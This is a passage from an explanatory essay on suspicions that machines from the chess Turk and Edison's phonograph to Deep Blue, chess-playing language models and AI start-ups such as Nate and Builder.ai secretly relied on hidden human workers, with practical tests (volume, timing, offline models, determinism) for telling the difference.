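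Poe was right that a man was hidden in the chess Turk, but wrong about how the man followed the game. He thought the operator's head was inside the figure, looking out through gauze in its chest. He rejected the idea that the machine used magnets because, he reasoned, a magnet in a spectator's pocket would disrupt it.

One of Poe's observations is also hard to reconcile with Mitchell's account. Poe noticed that the Turk's shoulder stirred about two seconds before its arm moved. He wrote that if the opponent, who played at a separate table, took back his move in that interval, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had not yet changed the Turk's own board. An operator who relied on the iron disks couldn't have seen the opponent take back the move. The operator may have heard the opponent protest, or Poe may have seen what he expected to see.

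### A ventriloquist at the Academy of Sciences

Edison's phonograph was much simpler than a chess-playing machine would have been. A person spoke into a mouthpiece, and the sound shook a thin plate. A needle attached to the plate pressed dents into tinfoil on a turning cylinder. When the needle ran over the dents again, they shook the plate in the same way and reproduced the voice.

In March 1878 the physicist Théodose du Moncel presented the phonograph to the French Academy of Sciences. According to *The Phonograph In France*, a newspaper report of the demonstration, the operator greeted the Academy in French with a strong English accent, and the machine repeated the greeting in a falsetto, with the same accent. The members applauded and burst out laughing. Du Moncel then checked that there was no trick.

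Nature's *Charge of Ventriloquism*, from 19 September, describes anxiety among Academy members who could not understand the electrical inventions that du Moncel kept presenting. One wanted to make him repeat every experiment in front of them, and some said that a ventriloquist had exhibited the phonograph. The Academy's official proceedings left the exchange out.

According to Nature's *Not a Thinking Machine*, Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud declared on 30 September that the experiments with the phonograph and the microphone must be the work of ventriloquists. Bouillaud, an eminent doctor of 82, was an expert on speech and had argued since the 1820s that it depends on the front part of the brain. His expertise may have made it harder for him to accept that a piece of metal foil could talk.

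A week later du Moncel brought a different device, a "singing condenser" of paper and tinfoil sheets connected to an electrical coil. He went into another room with a colleague, closed the door and sang, and his voice came out of the sheets of paper. This was a good test because a ventriloquist relies on an audience that can hear him but is looking in the wrong place, and du Moncel was singing in a separate room. The test didn't involve the phonograph, but at the end of the same meeting he performed the main phonograph experiments himself, without the hired operator whom members had suspected.

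Bouillaud dropped the charge of ventriloquism without admitting it. He read out a long passage from Descartes and argued that speaking is partly intellectual work, so neither device was *really* speaking. The Academy roared with laughter. His new position was more defensible than his old one, but it was about the meaning of a word, so no experiment with tinfoil could have refuted it.

The best-known version of the story is more dramatic. The astronomer Camille Flammarion wrote in *L'Inconnu* (1900) that he was present in March when Bouillaud leapt at du Moncel, seized him by the collar and called him a wretch who was trying to fool them with a ventriloquist. Scientific Russia's modern retelling, *В 1878 году на заседании Французской Академии физик де Монсель демонстрировал фонограф*, has Bouillaud "allegedly" taking the demonstrator by the throat. Neither of Nature's reports mentions an attack,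 and Flammarion published his account 22 years later, so I consider the assault doubtful. The accusation is better supported, because Nature reported it within days.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Kasparov was in a much better position than Bouillaud to judge the machine he faced. He was the world chess champion, had beaten an earlier version of IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, and knew the habits of chess programs well. Most of them tended to take material when they could, so he could often draw them into a mistake by offering a pawn.

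Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 rematch against Deep Blue in New York. In game 2, on 4 May, Deep Blue could have sent its queen after two weak pawns at move 36. Grandmaster John Nunn noted at the time that most computers would have taken the material, and that this would have given Kasparov's pieces room to fight back. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns, then placed its bishop where it blocked Kasparov's only hope of counterplay. Kasparov lost the game and suspected that a strong human player had chosen the moves.

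At a press conference, Kasparov stopped just short of accusing IBM. *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, a news report from the match, quotes him as saying that things in the match were "well beyond my understanding". He asked for the computer's logs, especially those for game 2. Chung-Jen Tan, who led IBM's team, said that nobody had helped the machine during play.

Kasparov's surprise was stronger evidence of human help than a beginner's would have been, because he could have explained nearly every move by the chess programs he knew. But Deep Blue was quite different from those programs, since IBM had built special chips for it and hired grandmasters to improve its judgement of positions. A move that would be very surprising from a home computer could be quite likely from Deep Blue, and Kasparov had seen few games by the new version. The grandmasters' work was no secret, and it doesn't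 count as hidden help unless they also intervened during the games.

IBM's conduct gave Kasparov other reasons for suspicion. It refused a rematch, dismantled the machine, and released the detailed logs only after the machine was out of service, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, dates the full release to 2000. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked with the IBM team, later attributed all this to indifference. He wrote in a reader's comment under a chess article that IBM had nothing to gain from another match and saw no reason to "prove a negative". That may be true, but if IBM wanted people to believe its machine had played alone, it had an obvious reason to let them check.

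The logs record how deeply the program searched, which moves it ranked highest at each depth, and how it scored them in hundredths of a pawn. One extract covers move 26 of game 2, a pawn advance that Nunn, a grandmaster, called "stunning" and that no home program he tried could find in normal playing time. The program switched to a bishop retreat when it searched ten moves ahead, then returned to the pawn advance at eleven, scoring it only slightly higher, at 0.46 pawns against 0.43, before its time ran out. Silver, who provides the extract, is therefore wrong to say that Deep Blue never considered another move.

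Another extract shows a blunder at move 45, when Deep Blue moved a rook and evaluated its position as 1.62 pawns ahead. Kasparov resigned, although he could have saved the game with a queen move that led to repeated checks. When told this afterwards, he said he still didn't understand how the machine could have missed it. Both a strong move and a weak one had baffled him in the same game. The blunder counts against the idea that a grandmaster was checking every move, but it doesn't rule out one who helped only at move 36.

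The disputed moves also look less remarkable now. Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, gave three modern chess programs the position at move 36, and all of them chose Deep Blue's pawn exchange. ChessBase, which published his article, was selling one of the programs, but anyone can repeat the test with Stockfish, which is free. The queen raid was playable too, if White followed it with the same bishop move. A program can therefore find these ideas without a grandmaster's help, which makes it possible that Deep Blue did so in 1997 but doesn't prove it.

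The logs are better evidence of that. Another commenter under Silver's article quotes Benjamin as saying that they show each move as the program's preferred choice just before it was played. The commenter objects that IBM could have edited the logs before printing them. That is possible, but IBM would have had to invent pages of convincing calculations for a move its machine hadn't chosen. The best check would have been to give Deep Blue the same position again in front of independent witnesses, but this became impossible once IBM took the machine apart.

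A designer of Deep Blue later said that a glitch in game 1 had kept the program from choosing a move, so it played an arbitrary one. Kasparov reportedly took this move for a sign of deep calculation. If so, he had overestimated the machine before he underestimated it, and both times he explained a move by imagining the mind behind it.

In *Deep Thinking* (2017), Kasparov recalled that he had always answered "I don't know" when asked whether Deep Blue cheated. He wrote that after twenty years his answer was no, though he still thought IBM had behaved badly. Someone can reasonably hold both views, because secrecy makes cheating possible but isn't much evidence that it happened.

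### A language model that played chess

The most recent dispute began in September 2023, when OpenAI released a language model called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Users soon found that it could play chess, at a level that most estimates put near 1,800 Elo. Elo ratings predict results. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

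$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 1,800 would expect to score about one point in 290 games against Kasparov in 1997, when he was rated 2,785. But 1,800 is still a good club standard, far above the level of most people who know the rules.

Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave the model the written record of a game so far, such as "1. e4 e5 2.", and let it predict what came next. The model beat Carlini, a computer scientist and casual chess player. In at least a few thousand moves, it never made an illegal one. OpenAI's more advanced GPT-4, trained to hold conversations, couldn't get through a whole game against him without breaking the rules.

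The puzzle got wider attention in November 2024, when a blogger who writes as Dynomight tested about a dozen language models against Stockfish on its easiest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that nearly all of them played as badly as expected, but that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. Dynomight suggested several explanations, including that OpenAI had trained this model on more chess games and that training a model for conversation ruins its chess.

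Some readers suspected that the hidden player was an ordinary chess program such as Stockfish. In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, a discussion that crescit_eundo started on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one person proposed that OpenAI had treated chess as a benchmark worth winning and handled it specially in this one model. Another suspected that the model recognised chess games and passed them to a chess engine. A third linked, as proof, to a proposed software change that added chess tests. But adding tests only shows that somebody wanted to measure how well models play. It might explain why a company would train a model on more chess, which would not be hidden help.

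The suspicion was plausible because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers, where customers couldn't see how it produced an answer and calling a chess engine would have been easy. A hidden engine would also have explained why a model that OpenAI compared to the older GPT-3 could beat newer ones at chess. But an engine should leave traces in how the model plays, and Carlini's experiments happen to be good tests for them.

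In the most telling test, Carlini took chess puzzles from real games and used a program to construct an absurd but legal sequence of moves that led to the same position. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after reading the absurd moves as after reading the real ones. A chess engine looks for the best move in the current position, so it should do equally well both times. Carlini suggested that the strange moves made the model predict the play of weaker players, or that they confused its record of where the pieces were. Either would make sense for a program that predicts text.

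Another test began with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model replied by bringing out its own king, which is a terrible move but a common response among people playing for fun. An engine trying to win would have taken advantage of White's mistake.

An even more revealing mistake happened by accident, when one of Carlini's colleagues castled on the king's side. In chess notation, this move is "O-O", and castling on the queen's side is "O-O-O". The text ended in "O-O", and the model added "-O", changing the opponent's move instead of making its own. This is a natural mistake for a program that continues text, but a chess engine receives the opponent's move already complete and cannot add to it.

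The model's errors fit this picture. It solved a puzzle rated 2,600 but failed some trivial ones, including one in which it only had to push a pawn. The French computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who ran hundreds of games in September 2023, estimated its rating at about 1,750 and found illegal moves in 16% of the games. Carlini found them less often, perhaps because the two set up their games differently, but chess engines don't make illegal moves.

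A determined sceptic could still defend the theory by supposing that OpenAI weakened its engine and used it only for normal-looking games, leaving jokes and absurd positions to the language model. This is possible, but the theory was attractive because it was simple, and it now requires OpenAI to have gone to great lengths to hide the source of a skill it never advertised.

Dynomight's second post, a week after the first, made an innocent explanation more plausible. According to Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model that had played badly, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by changing the instructions. Showing it three examples of a position and a good answer helped, as did making it write out all the previous moves before choosing the next one. Copying out the moves would not help a hidden engine, which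 would already have them, but it might help a language model by returning it to the familiar task of continuing a game record.

Willison also found a likely source of the skill. A December 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers mentions that GPT-4's training text included written chess games, all between players rated 1,800 or higher. This would explain why OpenAI's models could play chess when, as of November 2024, Willison knew of no other company's model that could. But nobody has shown that OpenAI used the same games to train gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two figures of 1,800 may also match by coincidence, since the one in the paper is the minimum rating in the training games, not the average.

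It is now clear that predicting chess notation can produce legal and reasonably good chess. In early 2024 the programmer Adam Karvonen published a small language model he had trained only to predict the next character in records of games. It played at about 1,300 Elo, and researchers have since read the positions of the pieces from its activations. Anyone can download its weights and run it on a computer that has no chess engine.

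Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because the company has not released its weights or a full account of its training data. Carlini's results make a hidden engine very unlikely, but they don't rule out one that OpenAI used only some of the time. It is also uncertain how much of the model's skill came from extra chess games and how much from not having the training that turned its successors into chatbots.

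## Real cases of hidden workers, and how to test for them

Some companies have sold human work as artificial intelligence, and US prosecutors have charged the founder of one with fraud, so people who suspect a hidden worker are sometimes right. But the best-known cases came to light because insiders talked to reporters or companies had to disclose their methods, and hardly ever because a customer couldn't see how the technology worked.

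The companies could use people because they received few enough requests for a small staff to handle, or because their customers were used to waiting. Both conditions are fairly easy to check, and a large chatbot meets neither.

### The shopping app Nate

Nate was an American shopping app. A shopper who found a pair of trainers on any retailer's website could press one button, and the app would enter the size, address and card details and place the order. It charged $1 to save the customer a minute or two of typing, according to The Information, a technology news site. Albert Saniger, the founder, told investors that artificial intelligence did the work.

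In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. The indictment, summarised in the office's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Saniger had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently.

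A parallel civil complaint from the US financial regulator, the SEC (2025), describes how he allegedly kept investors from finding out. In February 2020 an employee of an investment fund asked him how often a human had to get involved. He replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% of the time on the sites Nate's customers used most. The SEC says people were completing virtually every order. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later.

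The same employee had also successfully bought something through the app, which showed that Nate could place an order, but not whether software or a person had placed it. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers would handle those orders promptly. He had told another fund that the average order took 10 seconds, faster than anyone could type one by hand. An investor could have learned more by placing a few orders from an email address the company didn't recognize and timing them.

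Most of Nate's employees didn't know either. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and told staff the rate was a trade secret.

According to the indictment, as quoted in PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025), a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 left Nate with a backlog of orders, and Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania. The backlog was a strong clue for anyone inside the company who saw it, because a disaster in the Philippines shouldn't delay software running somewhere else. The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (2025) says the disaster caused the deception to unravel, but the public found out only in June 2022, when The Information published insiders' accounts, including that Nate sometimes placed orders hours after the customer pressed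 the button. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023.

The Information's sources said people handled between 60% and 100% of transactions during 2021, according to Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud*. The prosecutors' figure of zero automation is compatible with this range. The SEC says Nate began completing a significant portion of orders with simple bots in the autumn of 2021, after investors had bought about $34 million of shares that spring. These bots worked only on websites they had been trained on. Saniger had previously dismissed such programs as "dumb bots".

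Nate could hide the manual work because there was so little of it. Analytics Insight's *Lazy People Fall for AI Auto-Fill Customer Info*, a second-hand account, reports that Nate handled about 100 orders a day in late 2021. If each order took two minutes, that would be less than three and a half hours of typing a day. Orders then surged when the company gave new customers $50 to spend, so it would have needed more people for a while.

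Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and received bail on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). *The First Real Test* (2026), a June briefing from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes both cases as still in their early stages, with a status conference in the criminal case set for 5 November. The claims in the indictment and the complaint are therefore still allegations, although The Information had reported the use of Philippine workers three years before the charges.

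### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Customers in Amazon's Just Walk Out shops take items and leave, and a system of cameras and sensors works out the bill. In April 2024 Amazon said it would remove the system from its US grocery stores. A story then spread online that the system was really a thousand people in India watching the shoppers.

The story came from a report The Information had published nearly a year earlier, and the site complained that people were now distorting it. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, the original report said that over 1,000 remote workers labelled video to train the system and reviewed cases where it had failed. In mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, and Amazon's target was 20 to 50.

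In a statement quoted by *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, Amazon said reports that Just Walk Out relied on "human reviewers watching from afar" were untrue. That denies live surveillance, but The Information's figures could still be right if people reviewed recordings afterwards. An Amazon spokesman quoted by Entrepreneur also said that employees looked into only "a small minority" of visits, which is harder to reconcile with The Information's figure of 70%.

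Both sides may be telling the truth. Amazon was speaking in 2024 about a system it had been improving since 2022. They may also have counted different things, because a worker who labels a video to train the software looks at a purchase without deciding what the customer pays. An Amazon executive quoted in Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out* said the claims had "no factual basis" and that small shops needed little or no human intervention. This goes too far if it denies any human role, since Amazon had confirmed to The Information that it used human moderators, according to USA Today's *How does Just Walk Out know what I’m buying?*. Amazon declined to say how many moderators it used.

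The timing of a customer's receipt can show what the workers did. If the receipt had to wait for them, they were doing part of a cashier's job, and if it had already gone out, they were helping to train the next version of the software. McGraw Hill's *Amazon Abandons Just Walk Out Cashier System* (2024), a page for business students, says that customers often waited hours for receipts while workers rewatched the videos, which suggests that at least some bills depended on a person.

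Even on the least favorable figures, about 300 in every 1,000 sales went through without a review. The system needed far more human help than planned, but the viral story described it as having no working technology and presented this as the reason Amazon removed it from the grocery stores. Dilip Kumar, the system's co-inventor, disputed that explanation in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. Amazon's stated reason was that people buying a lot of groceries want to see the running total, and Just Walk Out showed them the total only after they had left.

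### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company originally called Engineer.ai, sold custom apps. Its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, said in 2018 that its technology could build more than 80% of an app in about an hour. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal, citing documents and people familiar with the company, reported that human engineers in India and elsewhere did most of the programming. The company replied that it had always described its technology as "human-assisted".

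Builder.ai nevertheless raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft. It collapsed in May 2025, after a lender seized most of its cash. Bloomberg reported that the company had told lenders to expect about $220 million in revenue for 2024, when the real figure was about $55 million. Prosecutors in New York reportedly asked for its financial records. Inflating revenue would be serious, but it is not evidence of who wrote the code.

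Days later, a social media post claimed that Builder.ai's AI assistant, Natasha, had really been 700 engineers in India pretending to be a machine. News sites around the world repeated it. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, at first believed the claim but retracted it after interviewing former engineers. They told him a small team had built a real code-generating tool on top of language models from other companies. Hundreds of developers had also worked on customers' apps, but they were doing ordinary programming, not impersonating Natasha.

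The account that engineers gave Orosz is much more plausible than the post, though they may have wanted to protect their reputations. A code generator produces hundreds of lines in a minute or so, and a person posing as one would have to type at that speed. But a customer who orders a whole app expects to wait weeks or months, long enough for people to write it. The evidence supports the old complaint that Builder.ai exaggerated how much of the work it had automated, but gives very little support to the story of 700 impostors.

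### Cars and robots with people on call

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, also has staff who help its cars remotely. In February 2026 its chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of them work in the Philippines, and some people concluded that foreign workers were driving the cars. Waymo had described the staff in a 2024 blog post, but few passengers are likely to have read it.

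According to Waymo, the car sends a worker a request for help when it meets something confusing, such as a lane closed by roadworks. The worker looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a route, but the car still does the driving. In a letter after the hearing, Waymo said that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. If the workers were secretly driving, each would have to steer about 14 cars at once even with only a third of the fleet on the road.

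This calculation depends on Waymo's own count of its workers, but distance would also make it hard to steer a car from Manila. If the pictures and commands together take a quarter of a second to cross the Pacific, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour moves more than three metres before it responds. A worker could cope with that delay when choosing a lane, but not when braking for a child.

1X's household robot NEO is much closer to the popular suspicion. The company began taking orders for it in October 2025, at $20,000. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it, an employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X openly tells customers that its staff will operate the robot, with the owner's permission, for chores it hasn't learned, so the human labour isn't hidden. But someone who had seen only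 a video of the robot could easily have thought it was acting alone.

### Counting the typists

The simplest test of whether people could be writing a chatbot's answers is to work out how many people it would take. OpenAI told the news site Axios in July 2025 that ChatGPT users sent 2.5 billion prompts a day. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study OpenAI published with academic economists that September, reports 18 billion messages a week, or about 2.6 billion a day.

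Suppose the average answer is 200 words long and a typist writes 40 words a minute for eight hours, without pausing to read the question or think. The number of typists needed is

$$\frac{2.5 \times 10^9 \times 200}{40 \times 60 \times 8} \approx 26{,}000{,}000$$

If the hidden workers had two days off a week, OpenAI would need about 36 million of them, more than the number of people employed in the United Kingdom. They would also have to include people who know organic chemistry, Finnish and tax law.

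The conclusion would hold even if the assumptions were quite wrong. If answers averaged 50 words and everyone typed 100 words a minute, the company would still need 2.6 million people. The same is true if OpenAI exaggerated its number of prompts tenfold. Reporters discovered Nate's secret even though it involved only hundreds of contractors, so millions of typists would be very hard to keep secret.

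Typists would also be expensive. At 40 words a minute, a 200-word answer takes five minutes, so even at $2 an hour each answer would cost about 17 cents in wages. For ChatGPT's 2.5 billion answers a day, that comes to about $150 billion a year, largely to serve people who use it for free. Cost is a weaker test for smaller companies. Nate charged $1 an order, and two minutes of work at $2 an hour costs about 7 cents, so it could have paid its typists from the fee.

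The calculation can't rule out that people handle a small share of the answers. If staff checked one answer in 10,000, they would have 250,000 to read each day. At a minute each, one person could read 480 in an eight-hour shift, so about 520 people would be enough. AI companies do have staff read some conversations, for example to investigate abuse, and their privacy policies generally say so. It is reasonable for a user to worry that a stranger may read what she types, and the volume test doesn't settle that concern.

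Volume also can't rule out hidden workers at a start-up that answers a hundred requests a day, because two or three people could do that. A prospective buyer could ask for a trial in which it sends a thousand different requests in the same minute, at a time the seller doesn't know in advance. A program may slow down under that load, but three people would need days to answer them all.

### Timing the answers

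A person also needs time to write each answer. A chatbot usually starts replying within a few seconds and may finish 200 words in under ten seconds. A very fast typist, at 120 words a minute, would need 100 seconds. If the question is too new for anyone to have written the answer in advance, anyone with a stopwatch can show that no person is writing it as it appears.

The test works less well when the output is short. Presto Automation sold American restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. In December 2023 it emerged that workers in the Philippines were helping to complete over 70% of the orders, according to PhilSTAR Life. There was no obvious delay, because a worker can listen to an order and enter it while the customer is still speaking. The company had disclosed the figure in a filing to the SEC. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had misled investors about the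 system, and the company settled without admitting or denying this.

A slow reply is poor evidence that a person wrote it. Some language models write thousands of words of reasoning before they show an answer, which can take minutes, and a busy service may queue requests. A programmer can also add a delay, as Jones and Bergen did to make their chatbots seem human.

The pattern of delays can reveal more than their length. Nate fell behind when disaster struck the Philippines. A customer could check whether a service slows down at night or on public holidays in the country where she suspects the staff work, or when a request contains a photograph that is hard to make out. Software also slows down at times, but its slowdowns are unlikely to coincide with one country's public holidays.

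### Running a model without a network

Some companies publish the weights of their language models, so anyone can completely rule out hidden workers for one model on one computer. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and it runs on a good laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. A user can download the weights and the software that runs them, turn off the wireless connection, and ask for something nobody could have prepared, such as a limerick about her neighbour's cat and this morning's burnt toast.

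If a limerick appears, the laptop produced it, because nobody outside could have received the question or sent a reply. A suspicious user can repeat the test in a cellar, or watch the laptop's fan and battery to confirm that it is doing heavy computation. She doesn't need to understand what the weights do, any more than the shopkeeper needs to understand his calculator.

A successful test of gpt-oss-20b refutes the general claim that a machine can't write such things without a person, but it doesn't show that any other service runs without hidden workers. ChatGPT, for example, uses different weights on OpenAI's computers, which the test doesn't examine. A start-up might even advertise a well-known open model and send difficult requests to people in a call centre.

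The offline test makes the suspicion less plausible, because a company that can download a working model for free has little reason to hire typists. It is more tempted to use people where the model is unreliable. Amazon used them for purchases its cameras couldn't identify, and Waymo used them for roads its cars had trouble interpreting. A buyer should test the hardest cases she expects to have, since a service may handle the easy ones automatically and pass the rest to people.

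If a service claims to run a published model, a customer can send the same questions to the service and to her own copy and compare the answers. A close match on hundreds of unusual questions is strong evidence that the service answered them with that model or one very like it. The match doesn't show how the service treats other customers. Nate allegedly gave investors special treatment, so the questions should come from an ordinary account and look like ordinary business.

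Nobody outside the company can make this comparison for a closed model. An independent inspector could instead visit the data centre, cut off a machine's outside connections and ask it questions. Without an inspection, customers have to rely on volume, timing, cost and the risk that an employee will talk. Together, these make it extremely unlikely that people write most of a large chatbot's answers. They are much weaker evidence against occasional human help, or against a second program such as the chess engine that some people suspected in GPT-3.5.

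### Asking the same question twice

Exact repetition seems like a good test for hidden workers, because a program can write the same 200-word answer twice and few people could do so without keeping a copy. Chatbots usually fail this test because they choose each token at random, weighted by probability. Some services for programmers offer a setting called temperature zero, which makes the program choose the most probable token every time. In theory, the same weights and the same question should then always produce the same answer.

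In practice, language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and the other eight said New York City.

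The cause was rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With the usual 64-bit format,

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change such a large number, so the computer rounds it away. The rounding errors in a language model are usually far smaller, but they can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. The program then uses the chosen token as input for the ones that follow, so one different token can change the rest of the answer.

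Adding the numbers in the same order every time would give the same rounding errors every time. But a server handles requests from many users in batches, and common software changes the order of addition depending on the batch size. A user's answer can therefore change because other people are using the service at the same time. He and colleagues rewrote the relevant operations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical.

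The fix made the model slower. In another test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version. A company that wants to serve as many customers as possible therefore has a reason to leave the variation in, and different answers to the same question are no evidence that a person wrote them.

Identical answers are better evidence, but a service could have saved the first answer and sent it again. The tester can reduce this risk by changing the question slightly. At temperature zero, a program will often begin its second answer with the same words, while a saved copy won't mention the change. The test works best on a computer without a network connection, where the tester controls the settings and nobody else's requests can alter the batch.

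## Human work stored in the training data

If a model writes limericks on a laptop with no network connection, a person elsewhere can't be typing them. Someone who has watched this test can still say that people did the work earlier, and that the model only returns what they wrote before its training ended.

The claim that a chatbot's answers are stored human work is harder to dismiss than the suspicion of hidden staff, because part of it is true. A language model would be useless without an enormous amount of human writing, and companies pay thousands of people to improve its answers. Many people also already picture a chatbot as a database. The claim is wrong only if a model can give answers that nobody wrote, which depends on how much text it can store and what else it learns from that text.

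### The people behind the weights

Most people whose work goes into a language model never intended to help build one. They wrote the books, news stories, forum answers and computer code that companies collect as training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would take about 85,000 years to finish that much text.

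A model that has learned only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Companies therefore hire people to write demonstrations, which are example requests with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped OpenAI turn GPT-3 into a program that follows instructions. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 requests.

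The contractors also ranked answers that the model had written. A training program used these rankings to fit a second network, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. It adjusts the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Elo formula from chess on a different scale. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. Further training then changes the chatbot's weights so that its answers score higher, even on questions that no contractor has seen. A rater can therefore influence millions of replies without writing any of them.

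Some of this work is unpleasant and badly paid. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter. Companies also pay doctors, lawyers and mathematicians much higher rates to write hard problems and mark the answers.

OpenAI still relies on many people. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the technology site 404 Media, describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the replies. According to an internal document, projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. They are supposed to supply human judgement, but their employers fired some of them for using AI to do the work.

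Other contractors have to catch them. Their instructions call AI-detection software unreliable and forbid its use, so they look for repeated words, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work. One contractor told Cox that colleagues often post examples and ask whether they are AI-generated, and that the answer is usually yes. These reviewers suspect that a machine did work the company paid a person to do, which is the reverse of the chatbot customer's suspicion.

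A contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to choosing ratings at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too.

The contractors' work can explain a chatbot's manner and many of its habits, but the contractors can't have written answers to most questions in advance. If ten thousand people each wrote ten answers a day for 250 days, they would produce 25 million answers. ChatGPT users send 100 times as many prompts in one day. Many of those prompts are near-duplicates, but plenty concern a user's own email or an unusual situation, such as a dentist with a broken kettle.

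### A machine that stores every conversation

Ned Block's imaginary lookup machine would return only what people had written. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he describes programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which at least one party makes sense. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. When the user types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

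To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine could then talk exactly like her for an hour. Block still concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, for example, one of the programmers thought of it.

Block compares his machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies if an intelligent person is at the other end. But that person has to hear the question, whereas Block's programmers finished their work before the user arrived. Unplugging a laptop from the network would cut off a person replying remotely but wouldn't affect a machine like Block's, so that test doesn't rule out the fallback claim.

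Block writes that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is its own however much the parents did to develop it. So even on Block's account, a pun could be the machine's own despite the human work in its training, if the machine makes the pun rather than looking it up.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes Block's argument in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Both sides can agree that the machine would be a cheat, and neither position requires that anyone could build it. Block put the number of conversations at about $10^{1500}$ and answered that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible.

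A real chatbot has to fit inside a real computer. A table of long conversations would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, so take only single messages of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible messages is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

A model with ten trillion 16-bit weights holds $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits. Most of the $10^{94}$ sequences are gibberish, and a fair comparison should leave those out. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily" as he admits, that $10^{15}$ sentences of 20 words make sense. Even at one bit per reply, a table of replies to those sentences wouldn't fit in the model, and it would cover only the first sentence a user types.

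The count rules out a complete table, but a model could still copy a great deal. A student who can't have memorised every possible essay may still have copied the one he handed in, or assembled it from several sources. A model could similarly combine stored phrases, though it would then need some method for choosing phrases that fit the question.

### How much a model can hold

Measuring how much a model has copied is harder than it looks, because a model that prints a familiar string may have worked it out. Morris and colleagues give the example of $2^{100}$, which has 31 digits. A model could have stored that number from its training text, or it could have multiplied. Their measure compares the model with a reference model, and counts a text *x* as memorised only to the extent that the model finds it more predictable than the reference does:

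$$m(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

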